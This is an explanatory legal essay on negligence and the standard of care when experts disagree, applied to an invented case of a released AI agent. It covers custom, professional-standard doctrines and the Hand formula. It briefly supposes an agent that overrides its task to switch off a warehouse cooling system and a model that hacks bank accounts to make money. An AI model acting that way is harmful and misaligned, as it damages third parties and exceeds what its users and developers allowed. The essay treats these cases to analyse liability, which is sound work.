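# Reasonable care when experts disagree about AI safety

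## The legal question and the basic rules of negligence

Under the common law of negligence, people and companies must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care where the law requires it. Judges in England, the United States, Australia and other common law countries have developed the rules case by case. The rules apply to companies that build artificial intelligence, as well as to drivers, landowners, surgeons and manufacturers. They become hard to apply when the defendant relied on a method that some competent experts trusted and others rejected. The following case is invented.

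A developer (a company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it) releases an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computer systems with little supervision. Before the release, the developer gave the agent alignment training, which is meant to make it act as its developers and users intend, and the agent passed evaluations of its behaviour. Many competent researchers think this training and testing is enough for such a release. Others have published evidence that the training fails in situations the tests did not cover. In one such situation, while carrying out a customer's ordinary request, the agent switches off a cooling system and ruins the stock of a warehouse owner who has never dealt with the developer or the customer.

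### What the warehouse owner has to prove

The warehouse owner is the claimant, or in American courts the plaintiff, and must prove four things: that the developer owed the owner a duty of care, that it breached the duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss is of a kind for which courts award money. Some lawyers count five because they split causation in two, as the legal scholar Bryan Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). The claimant bears the burden of proof and must show that each point is more likely true than not, so a claimant who shows only even odds on any point loses.

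Duty is usually easy to establish in the United States. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract. In one of their hypothetical cases, which is similar to the warehouse case, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law, though in 2024 they could find little if any case law on general-purpose models.

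In England a developer has more room to argue about duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the statement treats the scope of the duty as dependent on the facts of each case. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that, in the Taskforce's view, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The developer in the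 invented case would have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, since other researchers had already published evidence of this sort of failure.

Damage is easy to show here because spoiled stock is property damage. If the agent had only cost the owner some profits, many courts would have dismissed the claim as one for pure economic loss. Risk alone does not support a claim either. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence against anyone. A developer that releases a badly tested agent is in the same position if the agent happens to cause no damage.

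To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. Choi gives little weight to the argument that the AI model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for doing so. He sees more difficulty when the developer argues that no additional safety measure would have prevented the injury.

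The remaining element is breach, where the disagreement among researchers matters most. The court has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have released this agent based on this training and these tests, and competent people disagree about that.

### Knowing of a risk, responding to it, and causing the harm

Arguments about such a release tend to confuse three questions. One is whether anyone knew of the risk, or should have. Published warnings are strong evidence that someone did or should have. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that a court will more readily call the misuse of AI models foreseeable when experts have warned of the danger and companies have acknowledged it. But a company can know of a risk without being negligent, just as a carmaker is not negligent merely because it knows that some of its cars will crash.

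Whether the developer responded reasonably to the risk is a separate question. The answer depends on what else the developer could have done and how burdensome that would have been, given what people knew at the time of release. Whether the developer's conduct caused the harm is another separate question. If the owner complains that the developer ran too few tests, the developer can reply that any further test available at the time would also have missed the fault. If the owner argues instead that the developer should not have released the agent, causation is easy to show, because an unreleased agent could not have done the damage. But it is then much harder to show that a reasonable company would have given up the whole release. The claimant's choice of which precaution was missing therefore affects both questions, and a choice that makes causation easier to prove often makes it harder to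 prove that the developer acted unreasonably.

The 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, shows the difference between knowing of a danger and responding to it. It also set the standard of care that courts still use. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's two cottages. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire by itself. Opinions about this stack conflicted, but over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove of the danger. He had insured his stock, and he said he would chance it. He did cut a kind of chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the stack still burst into flames. According to the report, the chimney may have caused the fire, which destroyed the cottages.

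Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. Chief Justice Tindal rejected that rule because it would be as variable "as the length of the foot of each individual". He held that the jury had been right to compare Menlove with a man of ordinary prudence. The standard is therefore objective. Like Menlove, who trusted his chimney, a developer can be negligent despite sincere confidence in its alignment training.

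The comparison takes account of skill. Choi suggests that a court might expect someone who builds AI models to have the knowledge that goes with a doctorate in machine learning, and would not excuse ignorance of a commonly used technique. He also thinks that a reasonable builder need not adopt cutting-edge research that has not become established in practice. This would help the developer in the invented case if the contrary evidence were a few recent papers, but much less if the evidence had been accumulating for years.

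### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Defendants often answer that they did what everyone else in the business does. Lawyers call this custom. The ordinary rule appears in a New Mexico model jury instruction published by NMOneSource: compliance with industry customs or standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, has the same rule, as a second Open Casebook chapter notes.

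Custom is useful evidence because it reflects the experience of many people and shows which precautions are practicable, so a jury should normally hear about it. In one case, a foul ball struck a high school baseball player in an unprotected part of a dugout, and the trial judge excluded the school's evidence of custom. The Iowa Supreme Court held in 2017, in an opinion by Justice Wiggins, that this was an error. Custom can also count against a defendant. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that tests less than its competitors is therefore in a worse position than one that only matches them.

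A shipping case is the leading authority for the view that keeping pace with the rest of an industry may not be enough. On 7 March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia heading north, each towing three coal barges. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, around midnight on the 8th. By noon on the 9th they were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and its pumps failed. The tugs took off the crews, and both barges sank on the 10th. The owners of the coal sued the owner of the barges, who blamed the tugs.

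Four other tugs had left the Virginia Capes the same afternoon, also with three loaded barges each, and all four took shelter at the breakwater on the 8th. Three of their captains testified that they went in because they were worried by weather reports they had received by radio, including the forecast that the government broadcast twice a day from Arlington. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no reports. Their owner did not supply radios, and the captains' own sets, one of them home-made, did not work properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the forecast, which nearly settled the question of causation.

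In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, found nothing in the sky or the barometer that should have sent the tugs into harbour. He said the charge of negligence failed unless the tugs had a duty to carry a working radio. He found that duty in custom, because one captain had testified that 90 per cent of the tugs on the coast had radios, and Coxe considered this almost a universal practice.

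On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand reached the same result for a different reason. He did not accept that carrying radios was customary, since only one company equipped its tugs with them and the rest relied on their crews, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all". He therefore had to address the defence that Coxe had avoided, that the business had not yet generally adopted the device. Hand conceded that common practice is usually prudent, but held that it never sets the standard of prudence, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must in the end decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else does too. A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave warnings that a captain could get in no other way.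 A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges needed those warnings more than most vessels did. The tug owner was liable. Because the barges were themselves unfit for the voyage, the barge owner was also liable to the coal owners and recovered only half of its own loss from the tugs.

American courts still follow Hand. The citation tracker Syfert counts 381 citations to *The T.J. Hooper* across 89 courts, 67 of them in the last 25 years, including a 2023 decision in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar.

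Lawyers usually quote Hand's passage about the lagging trade, but his remark about divided practice is closer to the invented case. He wrote that there was no custom at all, since some tugs had radios and some did not. Where some people had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". Read broadly, this would be very bad for the developer, because it would let a court side with the more cautious researchers whenever a field is divided.

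The facts do not support so broad a reading. Neither judge mentions anyone doubting that a working radio would receive the forecast, or that the forecast was worth having. Tug owners differed over whether to bother with radios, whereas AI researchers differ over what works. Hand did not have to choose between two bodies of expert opinion. His opinion does mean, however, that the developer cannot win simply by proving that its competitors released their agents after the same training and tests.

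### The professional standard

Doctors and lawyers have long had a better defence than tug owners. Under the professional standard, as this report calls it, a court measures defendants against the accepted practice of competent peers, so the profession largely sets its own test. In Choi's account of the American version, a doctor is liable only for departing from established custom and may follow a minority school of thought even if the others vehemently object. The similar English rule, the *Bolam* test, can clear a defendant who has the support of a responsible body of opinion. If the professional standard applied to the developer, the support of researchers who thought its tests sufficient would be its defence. Under Hand's approach, their opinion is only evidence, and a court may decide that all of them were too lax.

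Courts have deferred to professions partly because judges and juries lack the training to settle professional disagreements, such as which of two schools of surgeons is right. A doctor who risked liability whenever a court preferred the other school would also soon choose treatments for how easy they are to defend. Choi adds that where a field has no consensus about what its members should do, actual practice may be the only usable yardstick. He thinks this arguably describes AI, where methods change fast and one standard would have to fit very different companies and uses. In his view, deference would not amount to self-regulation, because experts would still have to explain the custom in court, and obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

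But Hand's worry about custom applies here too. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that some AI companies may take too few precautions, and that competitive pressure can spread one company's laxity to the rest. A custom that forms this way is poor evidence of care. Even for American doctors, deference to custom is no longer secure. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that the American Law Institute's 2024 Restatement of medical malpractice lets customary practice inform the standard of care but not determine it.

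### Experts, judges and juries

Under either standard the court will need expert witnesses. An ordinary witness reports what they saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give an opinion on matters that a judge or juror could not be expected to understand unaided. The tug case had both kinds. The captain of one of the lost barges testified that, before the voyage began, it had been taking on a foot or more of water a day. An expert witness for the barge owner admitted that a barge leaking more than five inches a day was not fit to go to sea. Together, the two statements left Coxe little to decide about that barge. In the invented case, the experts would tell the court what competent developers were doing at the time of the release and how good the evidence for each view was then. The court would still decide whether the developer fell below the standard of care.

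In England, a judge sitting alone now decides both the facts and the law in nearly all negligence claims, and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Those reasons normally include why the judge preferred one expert to another. In the United States, either side can usually insist on a jury, which hears the experts, applies the judge's instructions and returns a verdict, generally without giving reasons. (*The T.J. Hooper* had no jury because it was a maritime case.) American appeals about the standard of care are therefore often about what the judge told the jury or which evidence the judge let it hear, as in the baseball case from Iowa. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the great majority of viable claims settle before judgment, and a settlement leaves no ruling for later courts to follow.

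## American courts and rival schools of medicine, from 1862 to the 2024 Restatement

In the nineteenth century, American patients could choose between orthodox doctors and rival schools of medicine such as homeopathy, which treats an illness with tiny doses of substances thought to cause similar symptoms. Osteopaths and chiropractors came later. According to LSU Law's *Schools of Practice*, orthodox doctors readily called homeopaths incompetent, so a patient who sued a homeopath might easily have found an orthodox doctor to condemn the treatment. But state legislatures did not discriminate among the schools, and judges were reluctant to let lawsuits be used to attack a school.

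Courts judged each practitioner by the tenets of that practitioner's own school. In *Nelson v. Harrington*, a Wisconsin court required the care and skill usual among physicians in good standing "of the same system or school". A similar rule governed who could testify, and some courts still refuse to let physicians criticise a chiropractor's care.

Later courts quote the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine's *Patten v. Wiggin* (1862) for the rule that jurors must not decide a malpractice case by "determining which school, in their judgment, is the best". In a very short opinion, Chief Justice Appleton approved the trial judge's instructions, which required the patient to prove that the doctor lacked ordinary skill or failed to apply it with care. A homeopath who carefully gave the usual homeopathic remedy therefore had a defence even if the remedy was useless.

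### Pennsylvania's two schools of thought

Pennsylvania's judges extended this rule to disagreements among orthodox doctors. The resulting defence, two schools of thought, protects a doctor who followed one of two or more accepted methods. The state's first modern case is the Superior Court's *Remley v. Plummer* (1922). William Remley, a steelworker, died under anaesthetic while a surgeon was operating on his crushed finger. His mother's two medical witnesses testified that the doctors should first have given him a heart stimulant, and should have stopped when the ether irritated his bronchial tubes, instead of switching briefly to chloroform. Seven surgeons testified that everything the doctors did was good practice. The jury found for the mother.

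The appeal court reversed the verdict and entered judgment for the doctors. Judge Keller objected that twelve laymen had decided a question on which eleven physicians could not agree. He added that giving the stimulant would not have protected the doctors, because if Remley had still died, other physicians could have testified that it had worn out his heart. Keller still let juries decide whether a defendant had given a treatment on which doctors generally agree. But where competent authority is divided, a doctor is not liable for following a treatment advocated by "a considerable number of his professional brethren in good standing".

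The defendants in *Remley* had most of the witnesses on their side, so Keller did not need to decide how small a school could be. His wording was ambiguous, because he used the phrase "considerable number" but also wrote of methods with "followers of respectable authority". The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania adopted the "considerable number" wording in *Duckworth v. Bennett* (1935) without really testing it. A surgeon had treated a boy's knee for two months before an X-ray showed damage at the hip, which left one leg an inch and a quarter short. Four other surgeons supported him, and the court thought he had at most made a mistake about obscure symptoms. In 1965 the same court approved a jury instruction that required only the support of "reputable and reasonable medical experts".

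The difference between the two wordings mattered in *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980). A surgeon was removing a piece of beef from Stephen Brannan's gullet when a screw on the forceps broke. The surgeon suspected a tear, but nobody prescribed antibiotics for sixteen hours, and Brannan developed an infection and later had a stroke. Brannan's own expert conceded that a "small respected body" of practitioners would have waited for a final diagnosis, but said that the great majority would not. The trial judge did not let the jury decide the case. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed, because a small respected body was not a considerable number.

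### *Jones v. Chidester*

Pennsylvania's lower courts nevertheless went on asking mainly whether a doctor's supporters were reputable. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania tried to end the confusion in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). In 1979 Dr John Chidester had operated on Billy Jones's leg. To keep blood out of the way, he used a tourniquet, which he tightened and released at intervals. Jones suffered nerve damage and developed drop foot, which makes it hard to lift the front of the foot. At the trial Jones's experts called this use of the tourniquet unacceptable, and Chidester's experts disagreed. The judge told the jurors that a doctor is not liable merely for choosing a treatment supported by "a reputable and respected body of medical experts". They found for Chidester. Jones asked for a new trial because the judge had left out the words "considerable number".

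Justice Papadakos described the choice as one between counting a doctor's supporters and judging their quality, and the court required both. A doctor's method must have the support of a considerable number of recognised and respected doctors in the field, though not necessarily a majority. The court required numbers because the defence is complete. Once a jury accepts it, the patient cannot win by showing that the other method was safer. The court thought the support of a small minority was not enough to justify that protection, but it did not say how many doctors would be enough.

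The defendant has to prove that two schools exist, which reverses the usual rule that the claimant must prove breach. Papadakos added that the burden "should not prove burdensome". If an expert gives factual reasons for believing that a considerable number of professionals agree with the treatment, the judge must put the defence to the jury, which then decides whether there are two legitimate schools. Jones got his new trial. The trial judge had concluded that a considerable number of reputable doctors used tourniquets as Chidester did, but the jury had never been asked to decide that question.

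Justice Zappala joined the opinion but "vehemently" disagreed with that last step. He thought the trial judge should decide, as a question of law, whether two schools exist. His objection has some force, because jurors who cannot tell which of two methods is better may not be able to tell a legitimate school from an illegitimate one either. The majority's rule is easier to defend if the jury is mainly deciding how many respected doctors use a method, which it can do without understanding the science.

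In 1989 a Pennsylvania appeal court held that the defence covers disputes about treatment but not about diagnosis. A doctor had mistaken a small boy's fatal pneumonia for an upper respiratory infection, and the experts disagreed about whether the diagnosis had been proper. This limit could matter for AI, because when researchers disagree about whether an AI agent has a dangerous fault, their dispute is closer to one about diagnosis than to one about treatment.

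### Does a school need a literature?

In *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998) the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had to decide what evidence proves that a school of medical thought exists. Two surgeons had removed a benign tumour from Hiren Gala's neck under local anaesthetic, so that his responses would help them identify the nerves. They misidentified the nerve inside the tumour and cut the vagus nerve, which controls the vocal cords. Gala lost his voice for a time and said he still had trouble speaking and swallowing. His expert blamed the local anaesthetic, saying it had restricted what the surgeons could see. The defence experts testified that many respected surgeons operated on the neck this way, but nobody could find a publication about which anaesthetic to use for this tumour.

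Gala argued that a school of thought needs support from a current textbook, a peer-reviewed article or a national association's recommendation. Justice Newman, for the majority, held that expert testimony was enough. Doctors learn from training, practice and lectures as well as from print, and a literature requirement would defeat the defence wherever the literature did not address the question. The patient's lawyer could still use the lack of publications in cross-examination. Newman contrasted an earlier case in which an oral surgeon had injected alcohol near a nerve. That surgeon could cite an ageing textbook and an older manual, but none of his experts had ever used the technique, and his defence failed.

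Justice Nigro, joined by Justice Castille, dissented. He thought a school was more than "a spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". It needed written teachings that were available when the defendant chose the treatment and that the defendant had consulted. He also found the testimony weak, because neither surgeon had removed a tumour from the vagus nerve before and the main example of other surgeons' practice was a colleague who operated in India. Justice Cappy, who sided with the majority, replied that doctors pass on much of what they know on ward rounds and at conferences. He would probably have accepted Nigro's rule for lawyers, because they rely mostly on written sources.

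### Respectable minorities and the Texas alternative

Courts in other states required less professional support for a doctor's choice than Pennsylvania's did. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* (Brown, 1993), a critical note on *Jones*, lists Arizona's *Borja v. Phoenix General Hospital* (1986) and Florida's *Schwab v. Tolley* (1977) among the cases that protected a doctor who had the approval of a respectable minority. This version of the defence requires reputable supporters but not many of them. The doctors in *Brannan* might well have been able to use it, since the patient's own expert had conceded that a small respected body would have waited.

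The Texas Supreme Court rejected both tests in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977). Dr John Phillips had treated Shelton Hood's emphysema by removing a carotid body, a small organ in the neck that senses carbon dioxide in the blood. By 1966 Phillips had done the operation at least 1,200 times, and he said it had helped 85 per cent of his patients. He admitted that the operation was highly controversial. Three physicians testified against it, and one said that doctors around the world had tried it, found it ineffective and given it up.

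The court refused to make doctors liable for every departure from accepted treatment, because that would prevent them from using their judgement and from experimenting. But it thought that references to a respectable minority or a considerable number might make jurors think the standard was "a poll of the medical profession". Texas courts ask whether the doctor used a treatment that a reasonable and prudent doctor would not have used in the same circumstances, which include the state of medical knowledge. The patient has to prove that the doctor did so, normally with expert testimony.

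The court sent the case back for a new trial and held that the hospital committee privilege did not protect Phillips's own records. Hood's lawyers wanted the patient files behind Phillips's published success rates, and the court considered those files relevant to whether he had reason to believe the operation could help. They would matter much less if the test were only how many doctors agreed with the defendant. Texas jurors still learn from experts what a prudent doctor would do, but the judge does not tell them that support from enough other doctors settles the question.

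### Counting supporters and weighing evidence

Brown preferred the Texas test. He argued that the respectable minority rule also depends on a head count, with a lower threshold, and that *Jones* had merely started a new argument about what number is considerable. The more serious objection is that many competent people can be wrong together. In *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024), Peters, a law professor who advised the drafters of the new Restatement, gives the example of radical mastectomy. Cancer doctors were so confident in this disfiguring operation that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades. Under *Jones*, their numbers and reputations would have protected them throughout. Peters adds that expert witnesses often do not know how many of their colleagues follow a practice, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could establish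 the number. In *Gala*, the experts testified mostly about their own experience and their impressions of what others did.

Like Keller, defenders of the doctrine answer that jurors would do worse. Justice McDermott, concurring in *Jones*, wrote that doctors disagree about whether to chill or heat, operate or wait, and that laymen cannot decide which was best. Peters replies with research on malpractice verdicts, which shows that doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think the patient should have won, and 70 to 80 per cent of those the reviewers consider toss-ups. When reviewers rate a patient's case as weak, juries disagree with them 10 to 20 per cent of the time, less often than the reviewers disagree with one another.

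These figures are good evidence that juries do not find doctors liable on flimsy grounds, but weaker evidence that jurors can work out which side of a scientific dispute is right, because the studies compare verdicts with the opinions of other doctors. In the toss-up cases, jurors seem mostly to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt, which often leads to the same result as the two-schools defence. Peters thinks this may be partly because the public distrusts patients who sue their doctors. A technology company could not count on jurors being as sympathetic.

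### When the whole profession falls short

The Washington Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). As Brown notes, the court held an ophthalmologist negligent as a matter of law for not giving a pressure test for glaucoma, although he had met the standard of his profession. The patient was under forty, and ophthalmologists did not then routinely test people that young. The test was cheap and harmless, and the court relied on Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. But the experts on both sides had agreed about the profession's standard. *Helling* is therefore authority for overruling a united profession when a simple precaution is available, and offers little guidance on choosing between two groups of experts who disagree about what works.

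*Helling* was unusual in taking the question away from the jury, but other states also stopped treating custom as decisive. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly done so by 2000 and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard. Wyoming's Supreme Court explained in 1981 that a doctor's negligence is not excused merely because others "practice the same kind of negligence". Other courts kept the old rule. According to a 2017 Wisconsin decision, customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective" to meet the standard.

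### The 2024 Restatement

The American Law Institute's members approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice on 17 May 2024 (*Torts*, 2024). Section 5 judges a doctor's work by what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. The Institute's earlier volumes had generally judged professionals by customary practice. The new standard is the care that doctors consider competent, which may be better than the care most of them give. If it is, a doctor cannot escape liability by showing that many others give the same poor care.

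The wording was a compromise. Early drafts presumed that customary practice set the standard, and lawyers who represent patients objected strongly. The later draft that Peters describes still calls prevailing practice "usually" competent, but the final test is what other professionals think, and jurors may not substitute their own view of good medicine. Mark Hall, one of the three law professors who drafted the Restatement, writes in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) that if professionals agree that something meets the standard of care, a jury may not overrule them, although it could overrule a tug owner. *Helling* therefore seems to go further than section 5 would allow, unless ophthalmologists had regarded their usual practice as inadequate.

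The Restatement also accepts that a profession may have several acceptable methods, and it does not require each to have a considerable number of supporters. According to Hall, a patient must show that the doctor met none of the acceptable standards. This favours defendants more than *Jones*, under which the doctor must prove that a second school exists.

Section 6 applies this reasoning to practice guidelines, which are treatment recommendations issued by professional or public bodies. Hall adapts an example from the Restatement's comments. A doctor follows a national task force's guideline and tells a low-risk patient that a mammogram every two years is enough. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. If her expert testifies that she should have been tested every year, the doctor can get a defence to a jury by relying on the task force's guideline,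 without calling an expert. If the patient has no expert and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice to test every year, she cannot get her claim to a jury. The outcomes differ because a doctor needs to follow only one acceptable method, and departing from one guideline does not show that the doctor followed none.

Two lawyers who represent patients, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, consider this one-sided. They also argue that many guidelines are unreliable or written to protect the people who issue them. Hall replies that a guideline is only evidence, which the patient may rebut, and that experts hired for a lawsuit can be just as biased. His reply is persuasive when the guidelines come from a body such as the task force, whose members must have no substantial conflicts of interest, but less so when potential defendants wrote them. Hall himself cites a 2014 case in which a federal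 appeals court refused to rely on a set of professional guidelines because their authors had moved away from "disinterested scientific inquiry and into litigation policy". An AI industry body that issued its own testing guidelines could expect the same objection.

A Restatement binds a court only once that court adopts it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expected states to adopt this one at different times and to different degrees, and many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. In February 2026 Hall noted that the final text was still unpublished, although courts may cite the approved draft. The US Supreme Court has cited the Restatement in *Chiles v. Salazar*, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, but that case concerned free speech and Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, so the citation did not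 make section 5 the law of malpractice anywhere. It is unclear whether any state's highest court has adopted the section.

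## How courts weigh small chances of grave harm, from 1947 on

When no professional standard protects the defendant, a court has to decide for itself which precautions were worth taking. Judges in America, England and Australia weigh how likely the harm was and how bad it would be against how much trouble it would have been to prevent. They do this even when experts support the defendant, because even a small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution.

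### *Carroll Towing* and the Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand, who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, wrote the comparison as a formula in another barge case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. A deckhand and a harbourmaster from the tug *Carroll* checked the mooring lines carelessly, and all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near its bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose and later invented a story to explain his absence.

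The Conners company, which owned the barge, wanted full compensation from the companies responsible for the tug and the harbourmaster. Hand had to decide whether Conners had also been careless by leaving the barge unattended. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the gravity of the injury multiplied by its probability (B < P × L). Economists call P × L the expected loss.

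Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, and that hasty work was to be expected. The burden was keeping a bargee on board during the working day, though Hand accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that Conners should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse, and left open whether custom might allow absences at night. Conners recovered in full for the collision damage, which the bargee could not have prevented, but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

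### A cricket ball and a pair of goggles

English judges made a similar comparison without algebra. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), which reached the House of Lords, a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club had hit a ball out of the ground that struck Bessie Stone outside her house, almost a hundred yards away. The fence was seven feet high, but because the ground sloped, its top stood about seventeen feet above the pitch. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed that six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years. Two people who had been club members for more than thirty years called this hit altogether exceptional.

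Stone argued that a single ball in the road was enough to warn the club of the danger. The Lords disagreed and restored the trial judge's decision for the club. Lord Porter held that a remote possibility of injury does not make an act negligent, since otherwise nobody could safely drive a car. The burden of taking precautions played little part in the decision. Lord Reid refused to consider how difficult it would have been to keep the balls in. He thought people should not play cricket there at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

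*Six and out?*, a fifty-year retrospective on *Bolton v Stone*, stresses the club's unusual lack of liability insurance and the importance people then attached to cricket. It suggests that the Lords left room for a different result against an insured defendant. But English courts have continued to use the decision. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, reports a High Court ruling that a London council had no duty to warn people on a park path about a cricket match beside it. According to the grounds of appeal published by The National Archives, the first judge had found a warning necessary and distinguished *Bolton v Stone*.

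In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950, reported 1951), the chance of injury was also very small, but the injury was much worse. Paris was a garage mechanic for the council, which knew he had lost the sight of one eye in the war. When he hammered a stiff bolt, a piece of metal flew into his good eye and left him blind. The council had not given him goggles. The trial judge awarded him £5,250. According to Casemine's *Paris v. Stepney BC*, the Court of Appeal reversed because it thought his existing disability did not increase the employer's duty.

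The House of Lords restored the award by three votes to two. Metal was no more likely to hit Paris than a colleague with two good eyes, but it could do him far more harm, and goggles were cheap. In Hand's terms, P and B were the same for both men, and Paris's larger L was enough to require the precaution.

In *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation* (1956), the Lords said that employers have a general duty to weigh the likelihood and possible seriousness of an accident against the difficulty, expense and other disadvantages of the precaution. Lord Cohen added that a clearly established practice still weighs heavily in the defendant's favour.

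### *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* and the need for a reason

In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the Privy Council rejected the apparent implication of *Bolton v Stone* that defendants could ignore any sufficiently small risk. The Privy Council, which sits in London, then heard appeals from Australia. Someone on the *Wagon Mound* had failed to close a valve, and furnace oil had leaked into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire damaged two other ships and a wharf. In findings reprinted in H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the trial judge said the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have regarded such oil as very difficult to ignite on water, and a fire as possible only in very exceptional circumstances. He therefore rejected the negligence claim by the damaged ships' owners.

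The Privy Council reversed him in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*. Lord Reid agreed that such a fire would be very rare. But he held that the ship's engineer ought to have known the oil could burn on water, and that a reasonable man would not ignore even this risk "when it was so easy to prevent it". Stopping the leak cost nothing and, according to the judgment, the discharge was an offence and was losing the ship's operator money, so there was nothing to balance against the risk.

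Under Lord Reid's rule, a reasonable person ignores a real but small risk only for a good reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. Someone who could remove the risk for almost nothing has no such reason.

In 1961 the Privy Council had rejected an earlier claim over the same fire, brought by the wharf's owner, because on the evidence in that case the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owner had little interest in proving otherwise, since its own men had been welding. A court's view of P therefore depends on what the parties choose to prove.

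### *Wyong v Shirt*

Australia's High Court turned these ideas into a two-step test in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). An accident on a lake left an inexperienced water-skier quadriplegic. According to Ng's case note, the skier had taken "deep water" signs around a channel to mean that the water in front of them was deep and safe. A jury found the council negligent, and the High Court upheld the verdict by four to one because a reasonable person might have found the signs ambiguous. Better wording or placement would have cost little.

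Justice Mason said a court should first decide whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk to the claimant, or to a class of people that includes the claimant. A risk that is "not far-fetched or fanciful" is real and therefore foreseeable, however unlikely. The court then decides how a reasonable person would have responded. It weighs the size and probability of the risk against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of reducing it, and against the defendant's other responsibilities.

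The Civil Liability Act 2002 in New South Wales raised the threshold to risks that are "not insignificant" but kept the weighing. The High Court declined to reopen the common-law test in 2007, according to Mondaq's *New South Wales -v- Fahy* (2007). It then applied the test in favour of a road authority after a young man was injured diving from a bridge. Mondaq's *High Court confirms that a defendant need only exercise reasonable care* explains that the authority's signs forbidding diving were a reasonable response, even though they had not stopped him.

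### When experts disagree about the chance

Experts' estimates of some AI risks differ by a factor of thousands. None of the courts in these five cases had to choose between estimates of P that far apart. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would eliminate a risk of a $10 billion loss. One camp of competent experts puts the chance of the loss at 1 in 100, and the other puts it at 1 in a million.

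If the first camp is right, the expected loss is $100 million, five times the cost of the precaution, so a company that omits the precaution is negligent under Hand's formula. If the second camp is right, the expected loss is $10,000 and the precaution is a waste of money. The break-even chance is $20 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 500, and the two camps' estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

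A company that does not know which camp is right can weight each camp's estimate by the probability that it is correct. If the first camp's weight is w, the expected loss is w × $100 million + (1 − w) × $10,000.

| Weight on the first camp | Expected loss | Is the $20 million precaution justified? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | No |
| 10% | $10,009,000 | No |
| 20% | $20,008,000 | Yes, barely |
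| 50% | $50,005,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $100,000,000 | Yes |

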